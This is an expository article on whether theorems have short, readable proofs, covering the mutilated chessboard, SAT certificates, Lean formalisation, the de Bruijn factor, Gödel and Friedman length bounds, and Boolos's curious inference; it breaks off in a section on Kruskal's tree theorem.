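# Whether every theorem has a short, readable proof, and what machine-checked proofs that nobody can read are worth

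## What are short proofs, readable proofs and machine-checked certificates?

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, from assumptions that its readers already accept. Proofs in journals and textbooks are mostly informal. They mix ordinary language with symbols, skip steps that a trained reader can supply, and gain acceptance when competent people read them and find no fault. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in an exact language so that a computer can check it by rule. Some formal proofs are far too long for anyone to read, and AI systems now produce such proofs for famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These proofs give new importance to the old question of whether a theorem with a long proof must also have a short one that people can understand.

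### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They cannot. Every domino covers one white square and one black square, so any area that dominoes cover exactly has equal numbers of each. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

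Someone who never thinks of the colours can reach the same conclusion by brute force. A domino has 108 possible positions on this board. The person places one on the first empty square, across or down, and repeats this at each following empty square. When an empty square has no free neighbour left, they go back to the last choice and change it. Once every branch has failed, the record of the search is a correct and complete proof in which each step is trivial. It does not show why the dominoes never fit, and its length grows very quickly with the size of the board.

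Programs called SAT solvers carry out a refined version of this search. They decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere) describes the usual encoding of the puzzle, with one variable for each domino position and clauses that together require exactly one domino on each square. A 20×20 board needs 760 variables and 2,552 clauses. No solver in the 2018 SAT Competition could settle that board within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat can settle it, but its proof exceeds 65 million clauses.

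One difficulty is that the encoding contains no colours, so a solver would have to introduce them. Many solvers use a single rule, resolution, which combines two clauses into a third, and every resolution proof for this encoding must have exponential size. Proofs can be much shorter if they may introduce new variables. Bryant and colleagues use such variables to keep a running total, modulo 3, of the horizontal dominoes that cross from each column to the next, weighting each domino by 1 or 2 depending on whether the sum of its row and column numbers is even or odd. These weights encode the colouring. With reusable lemmas added, their proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to about 384×384, and from about 380×380 onwards the proof is smaller than the list of clauses that states the problem.

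Heule and colleagues found a different short argument that doesn't use colours. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. If a full covering with the horizontal pair existed, so would one with the vertical pair, so the search can ignore the horizontal pair everywhere. A stronger proof system, PR, permits steps of this kind, and a PR proof for the 20×20 board takes 7,598 steps. They got the idea by studying proofs that one of their solvers had generated.

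The chessboard puzzle raises three questions about proofs that are easily confused. The first is whether a short formal proof exists, which depends on the rules. Resolution has none, but one exists if the rules allow new variables. The second is whether a person could understand the proof. The colouring argument is easy for anyone to follow, but nobody would want to read 7,598 clauses, even though a readable idea lies behind them. The third is how hard it is to find a proof, which is difficult for solvers and easier for some people than others. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reviews research in which chess players solved the puzzle faster than people who do not play.

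### Formal theories, proof systems and certificates

A formal theory has a fixed language, a computable list of axioms (a program can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom) and fixed rules of inference. A formal proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Its length is the number of symbols in it. Counting lines is easier but less reliable, because one line can hold a formula of any size. Paulson, in *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, compares a proof script of under 120 lines with a rival script of over 500. The ratio in characters, which Paulson considers a more accurate measure, is only 1 to 3.

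The broader term "proof system" covers any method for writing proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. Resolution and PR both qualify. The definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find a proof. *Logical Complexity of Proofs* (2020) recounts that Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow began the formal study of minimum proof length with a 1979 paper on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" that SAT solvers use.

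A certificate is a file that lets a program confirm a result, whether or not a person can follow it. A picture of 32 dominoes covering an ordinary chessboard certifies that a covering exists, but certifying that a board has no covering takes a proof. Early SAT solvers gave almost no supporting output when they reported that a problem had no solution, and Bryant and colleagues describe how this hid bugs that developers found only well after release. Since 2016, the main track of the annual SAT competition has required solvers to write out a proof, which a separate program checks. If the checker accepts the proof, faults in the solver no longer matter for that result.

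Mathematicians who want to formalise richer arguments use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the main example. According to Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct. Definitions, theorem statements and proofs are all code in Lean, and compiling the code checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes establishes its statement "without any need to read the proof itself". The reader still has to understand the statement.

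Lean's kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each proof step, is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. As long as the kernel is sound, errors elsewhere, including in any AI model that proposes steps, cannot let a false proof through. Volunteers have also built Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems for Lean. Slides from a 2026 course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Vietnam, give its size as 283,067 lemmas. Later authors can cite these lemmas instead of proving them, so Lean gets easier and faster to use as more people contribute, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains.

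### One small proof, written twice

Here is a prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Let *a* and *b* be even. Then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, so *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number.

In Lean the same argument can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
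    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. They introduce two natural numbers, give the names `ha` and `hb` to the assumptions that each is twice some natural number (∃ means "there is"), and end with the conclusion. The two `obtain` lines take the numbers *m* and *n* from these assumptions. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the required *k* and proves the equation by substituting for *a* and *b* and then applying the distributive law, `Nat.mul_add`.

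Commands such as `exact` and `rw` are tactics. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, translates them into the language of ordinary proofs: `exact t` means "The goal is true by t", and `rw` means rewriting the goal using certain equations. Lean turns the tactics into a proof term, a fully explicit object that the kernel checks. People therefore usually write something shorter than the formal proof itself. Bauer (2000), in *Length of formalizations*, made this point about Isabelle, an older proof assistant whose users supply hints from which the checker can efficiently generate proofs.

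Now change the definition. Say that a number is even when it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2:

```lean
theorem even_add_even' (a b : Nat)
    (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

The whole proof is now one word, which calls a general procedure for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. This makes the script shorter but not the proof term behind it, and a reader learns less from the script about why the theorem holds.

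### What makes a proof short, and what makes it readable

The length of a proof therefore depends on the axioms and definitions as well as the theorem. In the extreme case, a theory that includes the theorem among its axioms proves it in one line. Definitions have a less obvious effect. John McCarthy, who set the chessboard as a challenge for automated reasoning in 1964, later gave a proof on paper that Windsteiger (2001), in *On a Solution of the Mutilated Checkerboard Problem*, calls an elegant four-line proof. Machine versions have been much longer. Besides the script of over 500 lines, Paulson mentions versions of 400 and 300 lines in the proof assistant Mizar. Paulson's own is under 120 lines, largely because of how it defines a tiling: the empty set is a tiling, and adding a tile that overlaps nothing in a tiling gives another tiling. This definition allows proof by induction on the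 number of tiles, which suits the colouring argument exactly.

Even so, the script had to establish facts that informal accounts leave out, such as that an intact board has equally many black and white squares and that the board is finite. Finiteness matters because dominoes can cover an infinite board even after a single square is removed. Paulson needed a couple of hours just to find a machine proof that a domino has one square of each colour.

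Existing libraries and automation can make a formal proof much shorter. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised a one-page proof in combinatorics in about 270 lines. The formalisation is this short because they had already built the theory of sums of sets that the proof depends on, and Isabelle's automation handled many of the small steps. De Moura's slides, *Lean*, describe a similar gain in Lean, where a stronger tactic can close a goal in one step instead of fifty.

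None of this guarantees that a person can follow the result. Tan calls a formal proof readable when a human can understand it with no more difficulty than the corresponding informal version. Shortening a proof can make it harder to read. Paulson proves in three commands that two non-overlapping tilings together form a tiling, but the last command calls an automatic procedure to finish the proof, and he concedes that the script may be hard to understand. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson later write out the formula they are proving at each stage, which adds some lines but means the reader never has to guess it.

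Tan describes many proofs written by language models as correct but "write-only", with awkward definitions and disorganised code. One example is an AI-written disproof of a case of Ramaekers's conjecture, a statement in number theory. The code gives a separate name to the function that returns its input unchanged, and some tactics then cannot proceed until the proof replaces that name with its definition. Tan wrote a rival library entirely by hand, so is not a neutral judge of style. But Tan also reworked the AI proof into that library, which shows that an unreadable proof can be rewritten later.

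### The de Bruijn factor

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn asked how much longer a proof becomes when someone formalises it in Automath, an early language for machine-checked mathematics. He observed a "loss factor" that could be as large as 10 or 20 but did not grow as the translation moved further into a book. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* measures this factor by dividing the size of the formal text by the size of the informal one. Wiedijk compresses both files before comparing them to keep long variable names and blank space from distorting the result.

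The classic case is Edmund Landau's short book on the foundations of arithmetic, which L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated into Automath. The book takes up 189 kilobytes as a typesetting file and the formal version 736 kilobytes, a factor of 3.9. After compression, the sizes are 42 and 155 kilobytes, a factor of 3.7. Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists further measurements from 0.44 to 8.8, most of them close to four. Selection may partly explain this clustering, since people tend to choose texts that suit their system, as Wiedijk remarks there.

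Newer figures vary more. In an online discussion among Lean users, Carneiro and Chen (2020) considered how to measure the factor for Lean, and Chen compared one proof of 1,159 compressed bytes with a formal version of 5,931, a factor of about five. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson got a factor below 1, although the paper they compared against also contains a literature review and a bibliography. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes AI agents translating a body of mathematical physics into Lean. About 240 lines of mathematics in one chapter became about 650 lines of code, but a single four-line proof became 40 lines.

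Researchers disagree about what to count. McAllester (1993), in *Expansion Factors*, held that an honest measure includes everything one has to add to prove the theorem, including general-purpose lemmas and tactics. Carneiro would leave out supporting library code unless the informal text also covers it. McAllester's convention measures how much a theorem requires beyond what the system already had, while Carneiro's comes closer to comparing two accounts of the same argument.

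If the factor is a modest constant, any theorem with a short informal proof also has a formal proof only several times longer, at least where a good library exists. But Fortnow suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and a reader replying to the post reported values of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, whose informal proofs omit much of the bookkeeping. Another reader, pointing to a largely AI-written Lean library for the same field, thought that AI authorship affects the size of the code much more than the subject does. If that is right, the length of an AI-written formal proof is weak evidence of how long a proof the theorem needs.

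## Does every provable statement have a short proof?

In a fixed theory, every theorem has a shortest proof, whether or not anyone has found it. In the theories mathematicians normally use, that proof can be vastly longer than the theorem itself. Some statements short enough for a person to write down are provable, but even their shortest proofs would not fit in the observable universe.

Two theories matter most here. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for adding and multiplying natural numbers, plus a principle of induction. ZFC is the standard theory of sets, and mathematicians can carry out almost all of current mathematics in it.

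### No computable limit on proof length

Any theory with infinitely many theorems has long proofs, because a proof includes the theorem it proves and only finitely many theorems are short. In PA and ZFC, even the shortest proof of a theorem can be very long compared with the theorem. *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov* (Peccatte, 1998) reproduces a 1983 note in which the mathematician Joel Spencer considers rules of the form "every theorem of *n* symbols has a proof of at most *F*(*n*) symbols", where *F* is a function that a program can compute. No such rule holds for PA or ZFC, even if *F* grows as fast as 10^100 × 2^(2^*n*), one of Spencer's examples. Spencer calls this result a folk theorem that logicians surely knew in the 1930s.

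To see why, suppose that some computable *F* did work for a theory *T*. Then a program could decide whether any statement *S* is a theorem of *T*:

1. Count the symbols in *S* and compute the limit *F*(*n*).
2. List every string of at most *F*(*n*) symbols. The list is finite.
3. Check each string, by rule, to see whether it is a proof of *S*.
4. If one of them is, answer "theorem". If none is, answer "not a theorem", because a theorem would have had a proof within the limit.

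Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, give the argument in this form and point out that a program that decides provability would contradict Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By that theorem, a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some statement undecided, with neither it nor its negation provable. The blog post *nonasymptotic complexity results* (2011) explains why the program would contradict this. With it, one could take all the statements in order and add each to the axioms unless the axioms so far refute it. This would produce a consistent theory with computable axioms that leaves nothing undecided, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

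The argument works only if *T* is consistent and provability in *T* is undecidable. In an inconsistent theory, every statement follows from the contradiction by a proof not much longer than the statement. Calude and Staiger list PA, ZFC and the elementary theory of groups among the theories that qualify. Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of addition without multiplication don't qualify, because provability in them is decidable. Proof length in these theories has a computable limit, since a program can pick out the theorems of each length and search until it has found a proof of every one, though the limit may be enormous.

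The blog post also gives a more concrete version. If a computer program halts on some input, a theory with a little arithmetic can prove that it halts, for instance by writing out the whole run. But for any computable limit on proof length, some program halts on some input and every proof that it halts is longer than the limit. Otherwise one could find out whether any given program halts by checking all proofs up to the limit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

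A limit does exist, but it is not computable. Only finitely many provable statements have *n* symbols, so one of their shortest proofs must be the longest. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, expresses this limit through the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest output that any halting program of a given size can produce. A program only slightly longer than a statement *S* can try all possible proofs of *S* in order of length and print the first that works. If *S* is provable, the program halts, so the Busy Beaver value for its size is an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. If *S* has no proof within that limit, it has no proof at all. But the Busy Beaver function eventually outgrows every computable function, so there is no general way to calculate when to stop looking.

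Spencer also points out a gap in the popular summary that "short theorems can have long proofs". The argument shows that for any proposed rule, some theorem breaks it, but that theorem might itself be very long. Closing the gap requires a particular short theorem that has no short proof.

### A sentence about its own proof

Given a consistent theory *T*, such as PA, and a number *k*, we want to write a sentence *G* in the language of arithmetic that means "This sentence has no proof in *T* of at most *k* symbols."

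Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so the construction takes two steps. The first step gives every formula and every proof a code number. The statement "*p* is the code of a proof, with at most *k* symbols, of the sentence with code *s*" is then about numbers, and a program can check it. The second step uses the formula *D*(*x*), defined as "Putting the number *x* into the formula with code *x* gives a sentence that has no proof in *T* of at most *k* symbols." Let *d* be the code of this formula. The sentence *D*(*d*) is then about the result of putting *d* into the formula with code *d*. That result is *D*(*d*) itself, so *D*(*d*) is the sentence *G*.

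Suppose *T* had a proof of *G* with at most *k* symbols. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, and *T* can reproduce any such calculation. So *T* would prove that *G* has a proof of at most *k* symbols, which is the negation of *G*. But *T* would also prove *G*, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent *T* therefore has no such proof, and since this is what *G* states, *G* is true.

*T* can still prove *G*. Only finitely many strings have at most *k* symbols, and *T* can be used to check by calculation that each one is not a proof of *G*. Together, these checks prove *G*. Gödel's original 1931 sentence concerned proofs of any length, so no finite list of checks could settle it.

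The shortest proof of *G* therefore has more than *k* symbols, but *G* itself can be far shorter. Let *k* be 10^100. If numbers could be written only by adding one to zero repeatedly, *G* would need about 10^100 symbols just to mention *k*. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) instead uses binary numerals, whose length grows only with the number of digits. In binary, 10^100 has 333 digits, so an arithmetical expression for it takes a few thousand symbols. The rest of *G* is mainly the definition of a proof in *T*, which is the same for every *k*, and the code *d*, whose length also grows only with the number of digits in *k*.

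Calude and Staiger discuss the same sentence with a number just above 10^80, a crude estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe. Nobody could write out its proof, even by putting one symbol on every particle. If the number were 10^100, each particle would have to carry 10^20 symbols.

A few paragraphs can establish *G*, even though *T* needs so many symbols to prove it, because they assume that *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *T* cannot prove its own consistency. Adding that assumption to *T* as an axiom gives a theory with a short proof of *G*.

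*T* has a short proof that *G* is provable. If *G* has a proof of at most *k* symbols, it is provable. If it doesn't, the exhaustive check will succeed, and the record of the check is a proof. This reasoning doesn't assume that *T* is consistent, so it can be carried out in *T*. But *T* has no general way to move from "*G* is provable" to *G*, because that would amount to *T* proving its own soundness. Rohit Parikh described statements of this kind in 1971. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh showed that the gap between the two proof lengths can exceed any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height.

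Gödel had opened the subject in a short 1936 paper about how much stronger theories shorten proofs. The paper gave no proof of its main claim, and Buss (1994) supplied the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. Gödel measured length by counting a proof's lines instead of its symbols. Since a line can be of any length, there are infinitely many possible ten-line proofs, and searching through them as in the previous argument would never end.

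When length is counted in lines, adding axioms can also give every theorem of PA a short proof, as Buss describes in the survey of Parikh's work. For each proof in PA, let *A* be the theorem it proves and *c* its code number, and add the axiom "*A*, and *c* = *c*", with *c* written out in full. A program can recognise these axioms by decoding *c* and checking the proof. Every theorem of PA then follows from one of these axioms in the same small number of lines. The proofs are no shorter in symbols, because the numeral for *c* encodes the whole of the old proof.

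### Finite consistency statements

*G* is only about its own proofs, but a related family of statements is of more obvious interest. Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no proof in *T* with at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent *T* cannot prove the general statement that Con(*n*) holds for every *n*, but it can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n* by checking every proof of that length or shorter. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman studied how long a proof of Con(*n*) in *T* has to be.

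Friedman's answer was that a proof of Con(*n*) in *T* needs at least *n*^ε symbols, where ε is a positive constant that depends on *T*. Buss (2021) sketches the argument, which uses the sentence *G*, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Let *k* be a suitable small power of *n*. If *G* is false, it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. *T* can then prove that this short proof exists by writing out the check, whose length is at most a fixed power of the proof's length. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction in *T* of at most *n* symbols. This reasoning can be carried out briefly in *T*, so *T* has a short proof that Con(*n*) implies *G*. If Con(*n*) had a proof much shorter than *k* symbols, *G* would also have a proof shorter than *k* symbols, which is impossible.

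This lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem, as both Pudlák and *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) observe. If *T* could prove in a single proof that Con(*n*) holds for all *n*, it could then prove each Con(*n*) by substituting the number *n*. The substitution takes a number of symbols roughly proportional to the number of digits in *n*, which for large *n* is far less than the *n*^ε the bound requires.

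Friedman also asked whether *T* can prove Con(*n*) with a number of symbols polynomial in *n*. Checking every string takes exponentially many steps. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that a polynomial number of symbols is enough for a wide class of theories, including PA and ZFC. A proof of *n* symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and *T* can define truth for such formulas. *T* then proves that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. From this it proves, for each size up to *n* in turn, that proofs of that size establish only truths. Since 0 = 1 is false, no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in it. Like the chessboard colouring, this argument avoids an exhaustive search, but the resulting proof is still far too long to write out when *n* is large. The same method gives a proof of *G* whose length is a fixed power of *k* rather than exponential in *k*.

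For some theories the two bounds nearly meet. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, considers proofs that may name an object once they have shown that it exists. With this rule, the shortest proof of Con(*n*) has at least about *n*/(log *n*)² symbols, and in theories with finitely many axioms about *n* symbols are enough. Here is what the successive lower bounds come to for *n* = 10^100, leaving out the unknown constant factors:

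| Lower bound | Symbols needed when *n* = 10^100 |
|---|---|
| *n*^(1/4), Friedman's estimate in 1979 | 10^25 |
| *n*^(1/2), from Friedman's revised argument | 10^50 |
| *n*/(log *n*)², Pudlák's improvement | about 10^95 |

Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, explains that the first two figures rest on a guess that if a proof has length n, proving that it exists takes length n². Friedman now thinks that guess is much too high. Friedman originally wanted definite numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice, and by this account those were still unclear in 2017.

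If the last bound is close to the truth, a proof that *T* has no contradiction within *n* symbols is nearly as long as the longest proofs it rules out. It also uses the axioms of *T*, so it would do little to reassure someone who doubts *T*. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines such a doubter, Ulphia, who accepts only some weaker theory *S* and wants to know whether it is worth searching PA for a contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that when *T* is sufficiently stronger than *S*, the length of the shortest proof in *S* that *T* has no contradiction within *n* symbols grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. If so, any proof that Ulphia could accept would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

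It is uncertain how much stronger *T* has to be. Pudlák suggests that it is enough for *T* to prove the consistency of *S*, and reports Pavel Hrubeš's result that adding to *S* a true statement it cannot prove is not always enough. Proving the conjecture would be very hard, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method of finding them.

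### What follows for ordinary theorems

Logicians constructed *G* to have a long proof, and it has no other mathematical interest. In 1998 Pudlák said the ideal result would be a proof that a natural statement, such as the four-colour theorem or P ≠ NP, has no short proof in a theory like ZFC without the axiom of choice. He called this a very distant goal, because the known lower bounds covered only artificial statements, or natural ones in very weak proof systems. The exponential lower bound for resolution proofs of the chessboard puzzle also concerns a natural statement in a very weak system. Some combinatorial statements derived from Kruskal's theorem about trees come closer to ordinary mathematics, as the mailing-list post *length of proofs* explains.

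A theorem whose shortest proof is long is also not necessarily deep. A program can recognise sentences of the form *G* from their shape alone, for any *k*, and all of them are true if *T* is consistent. Calude and Staiger prove a more general result, based on Juris Hartmanis's 1976 work. For any computable function *f*, they show how to construct an infinite set of theorems that a program can recognise with some amount *m* of memory, but whose shortest proofs have at least *f*(*m*) symbols.

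These results also don't show how common such theorems are. Calude and Staiger argue that they are not rare, because all strings can be relabelled so that the set of these theorems includes every string with some fixed beginning. But the theorem they use applies to every infinite set whose members a program can recognise, so the same argument would make theorems with short proofs look just as common. They also give an infinite family of theorems with short proofs. For each positive whole number *x*, "2^*x* is even" has a proof hardly longer than the statement.

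None of this refutes the belief, stated in Spencer's note, that "short interesting theorems have short proofs." The logical argument shows that some theorems have only long proofs, but it gives no reason to expect those theorems to be interesting. In 1983, however, Spencer thought that two famous theorems with very long proofs had begun to count against the belief, though he allowed that somebody might shorten the proofs.

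If a theorem has a known proof of *L* symbols, we can find its shortest proof by checking every shorter string, so undecidability is no obstacle. But there are usually too many strings to check. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10^130 strings of length 100. Gödel asked about a faster method in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss quotes in translation. Gödel thought it quite possible that a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols in a number of steps proportional to *n* or *n*². One could then choose *n* so large that, if the machine found nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". Buss notes that this would mean P = NP and argues against it, on the grounds that finding mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines alike.

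Finally, each of these lower bounds applies only to a particular theory. Pudlák imagines that someone proves that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof from the usual axioms of set theory. That would explain why nobody had found one. But adding an axiom that says the usual axioms are consistent might allow a much shorter proof, and most people who accept the usual axioms would accept this one too. Pudlák therefore thinks it more reasonable to study weak theories too, and to find out which theories are adequate for which problems.

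## How much can new axioms, lemmas and definitions shorten a proof?

Mathematicians also shorten proofs without adding axioms, by proving a lemma once and citing it many times, or by giving a long expression a name. In some cases, these methods reduce a proof too long to fit in the universe to about a page.

### Adding axioms

Arithmetic comes in a series of increasingly strong theories. First-order arithmetic (PA) has variables only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Gödel claimed that each step up the series shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. For any computable function *F*, some theorem of the lower theory has a proof of *k* lines in the higher theory but no proof of *F*(*k*) lines or fewer in the lower one.

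If length is measured in symbols, the finite consistency statements Con(*n*) give a fairly easy proof that a higher theory can shorten proofs, as Buss explains. By Friedman's lower bound, the lower theory needs at least *n*^ε symbols to prove its own Con(*n*). The higher theory can prove that the lower theory is consistent and then substitute *n*. If *n* is the result of a fast-growing calculation, a short description of the calculation can replace the digits of *n*, so the higher theory's proof stays short however large *n* is.

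Gödel's own version, which counts lines, is harder to prove. Rohit Parikh in 1973 and Jan Krajíček in 1989 proved it only for languages whose function symbols take a single input, which rules out the usual symbols for addition and multiplication. Consistency statements don't seem to work here, so Buss's 1994 proof uses sentences that each state their own lack of a short proof in the lower theory. The higher theory must prove all of them within the same number of lines. To show that it can, Buss uses a theorem that converts any claim that a program never halts into a claim that some polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. Buss also gives a second proof without self-reference.

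Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that a single new axiom can have the same effect. Let *T* be a theory and *A* the new axiom, and suppose that no program can decide which sentences follow from *T* together with "not *A*". Then no computable function limits how much longer proofs in *T* are than proofs in *T* + *A*. The reason is simple:

1. Take any sentence *S* and consider the sentence "*A* or *S*".
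2. *T* + *A* proves it almost immediately, because *A* is an axiom. The proof is hardly longer than *S*.
3. *T* alone proves it exactly when *T* together with "not *A*" proves *S*.
4. With a computable limit, the search described in the previous section would therefore decide whether *S* follows from *T* and "not *A*". By assumption, no program can do this.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) check the theorem in Lean. They point out that if *T* contains a modest amount of arithmetic, every sentence that *T* cannot prove meets the condition on *A*. In one of their examples, the new axiom shortens a proof to about the logarithm of its old length, so a proof of 2^1000 characters would shrink to fewer than about 1,000.

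The theorem applies to any unprovable axiom, but the sentences used in its proof are of little use, because someone who accepts *A* learns nothing from "*A* or *S*".

Changing the axioms can shorten proofs even when it adds no theorems. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication has two sets of axioms that prove exactly the same sentences. The natural set includes induction. The alternative set includes, for each *k*, an axiom that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to *k* − 1 on division by *k*. Slides by the logician Pakhomov describe a family of sentences about division whose proofs by induction grow only polynomially with a parameter *n*. The alternative axioms can prove these sentences only with a remainder axiom whose *k* grows doubly exponentially with *n*, and that axiom has to list all *k* remainders.

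### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher and logician George Boolos published a small example in which the gain is easy to see. It has five premises. They concern an object 1, a successor function that we can write as "+ 1", a function *f* of two inputs and a property *D*:

1. *f*(*x*, 1) = 2
2. *f*(1, *y* + 1) = *f*(1, *y*) + 2
3. *f*(*x* + 1, *y* + 1) = *f*(*x*, *f*(*x* + 1, *y*))
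4. 1 has *D*.
5. If *x* has *D*, then *x* + 1 has *D*.

The conclusion is that *f*(5, 5) has *D*. If *D* means "is a natural number", this looks obvious. But *f* grows extremely fast, because premise 3 makes each row of its values repeat the operation of the row before:

| Row | Value of *f* | Value when *y* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(1, *y*) | 2*y* | 8 |
| *f*(2, *y*) | 2^*y* | 16 |
| *f*(3, *y*) | a tower of *y* twos, 2^2^…^2 | 65,536 |
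| *f*(4, *y*) | repeated towers | a tower of 65,536 twos |

The number *f*(5, 5) is much larger than anything in the table. The direct first-order proof starts with premise 4, that 1 has *D*, and applies premise 5 repeatedly to show that 2 has *D*, then 3, and so on up to *f*(5, 5). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, report Boolos's result that any first-order proof without lemmas needs a number of steps comparable to *f*(5, 5). Just writing *f*(5, 5) as repeated successors of 1 would take more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

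Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties. Call a property inductive if it holds of 1 and, whenever it holds of *x*, also holds of *x* + 1. Let *N* be the collection of objects that have every inductive property. The short proof then goes as follows:

1. By premises 4 and 5, *D* is inductive, so everything in *N* has *D*. It is therefore enough to show that *f*(5, 5) is in *N*.
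2. Call row *x* safe if the property "*f*(*x*, *y*) is in *N*", as a property of *y*, is inductive. If row *x* is safe, then *f*(*x*, *y*) is in *N* for every *y* in *N*.
3. Every row starts in *N*, because its first value is 2.
4. Row 1 is safe, because each value is the previous value plus 2, and adding 1 never leads out of *N*.
5. If row *x* is safe, so is row *x* + 1. Suppose *f*(*x* + 1, *y*) is in *N*. By premise 3, the next value in that row is what row *x* gives for the input *f*(*x* + 1, *y*). That input is in *N* and row *x* is safe, so the result is in *N* too.
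6. Applying step 5 four times shows that row 5 is safe. Since 5 is in *N*, so is *f*(5, 5).

This argument does not involve calculating *f*(5, 5). Ketland (2025) checked a version of it by machine in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* and puts the full second-order derivation at a page or two. Ketland's announcement of that work gives the length of the first-order proof as at least a tower of 65,536 twos. *A Lost Proof*, an earlier paper on the problem, points out that larger numbers in the conclusion can make the first-order proof longer than any chosen length, while the second-order proof hardly changes.

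Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic to properties of properties, and so on. None could solve it unaided. The researchers added two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of the property "*f*(*x*, *y*) is in *N*". With these, a prover called E found a proof of 45 inferences in 13.8 seconds. Two others, Zipperposition and Leo-III, took 86 and 231 seconds. When the researchers merged the two definitions into one, only E succeeded, but it took only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

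The provers had to discover the lemmas themselves, and E's proof contains the main steps listed above, including the step from one row to the next. Benzmüller and colleagues had not expected this. The provers did not come up with the definition, because their designers had built them to avoid steps of that kind to keep the search manageable. The researchers think a program could learn to supply it by a general recipe. When a problem defines a function by recursion, the program would introduce the smallest collection that contains the starting object and is closed under successor, then try to show that the function never leads out of it. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition by hand.

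### Trees

Boolos's inference is of interest only for studying proof length. Harvey Friedman, whose bounds on consistency proofs appeared in the previous section, has found examples closer to ordinary mathematics. They come from a theorem about trees that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960.

A tree here is a finite branching diagram with a single root. One tree embeds in another if we can match each vertex of the first to a distinct vertex of the second so that the point where the paths from the root to any two vertices separate is matched to the point where the paths to their matches separate. Kruskal's theorem is that in any infinite sequence of trees, some tree embeds in a later one.

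In Friedman's finite version, the first tree may have at most *c* vertices, the second at most *c* + 1, and so on. When *c* = 3, the longest sequence in which no tree embeds in a later one has 5 trees. One such sequence starts with a fork, a root with two branches, followed by unbranched chains of 4, 3, 2 and 1 vertices. The fork embeds in none of the chains, and no chain embeds in a shorter one.

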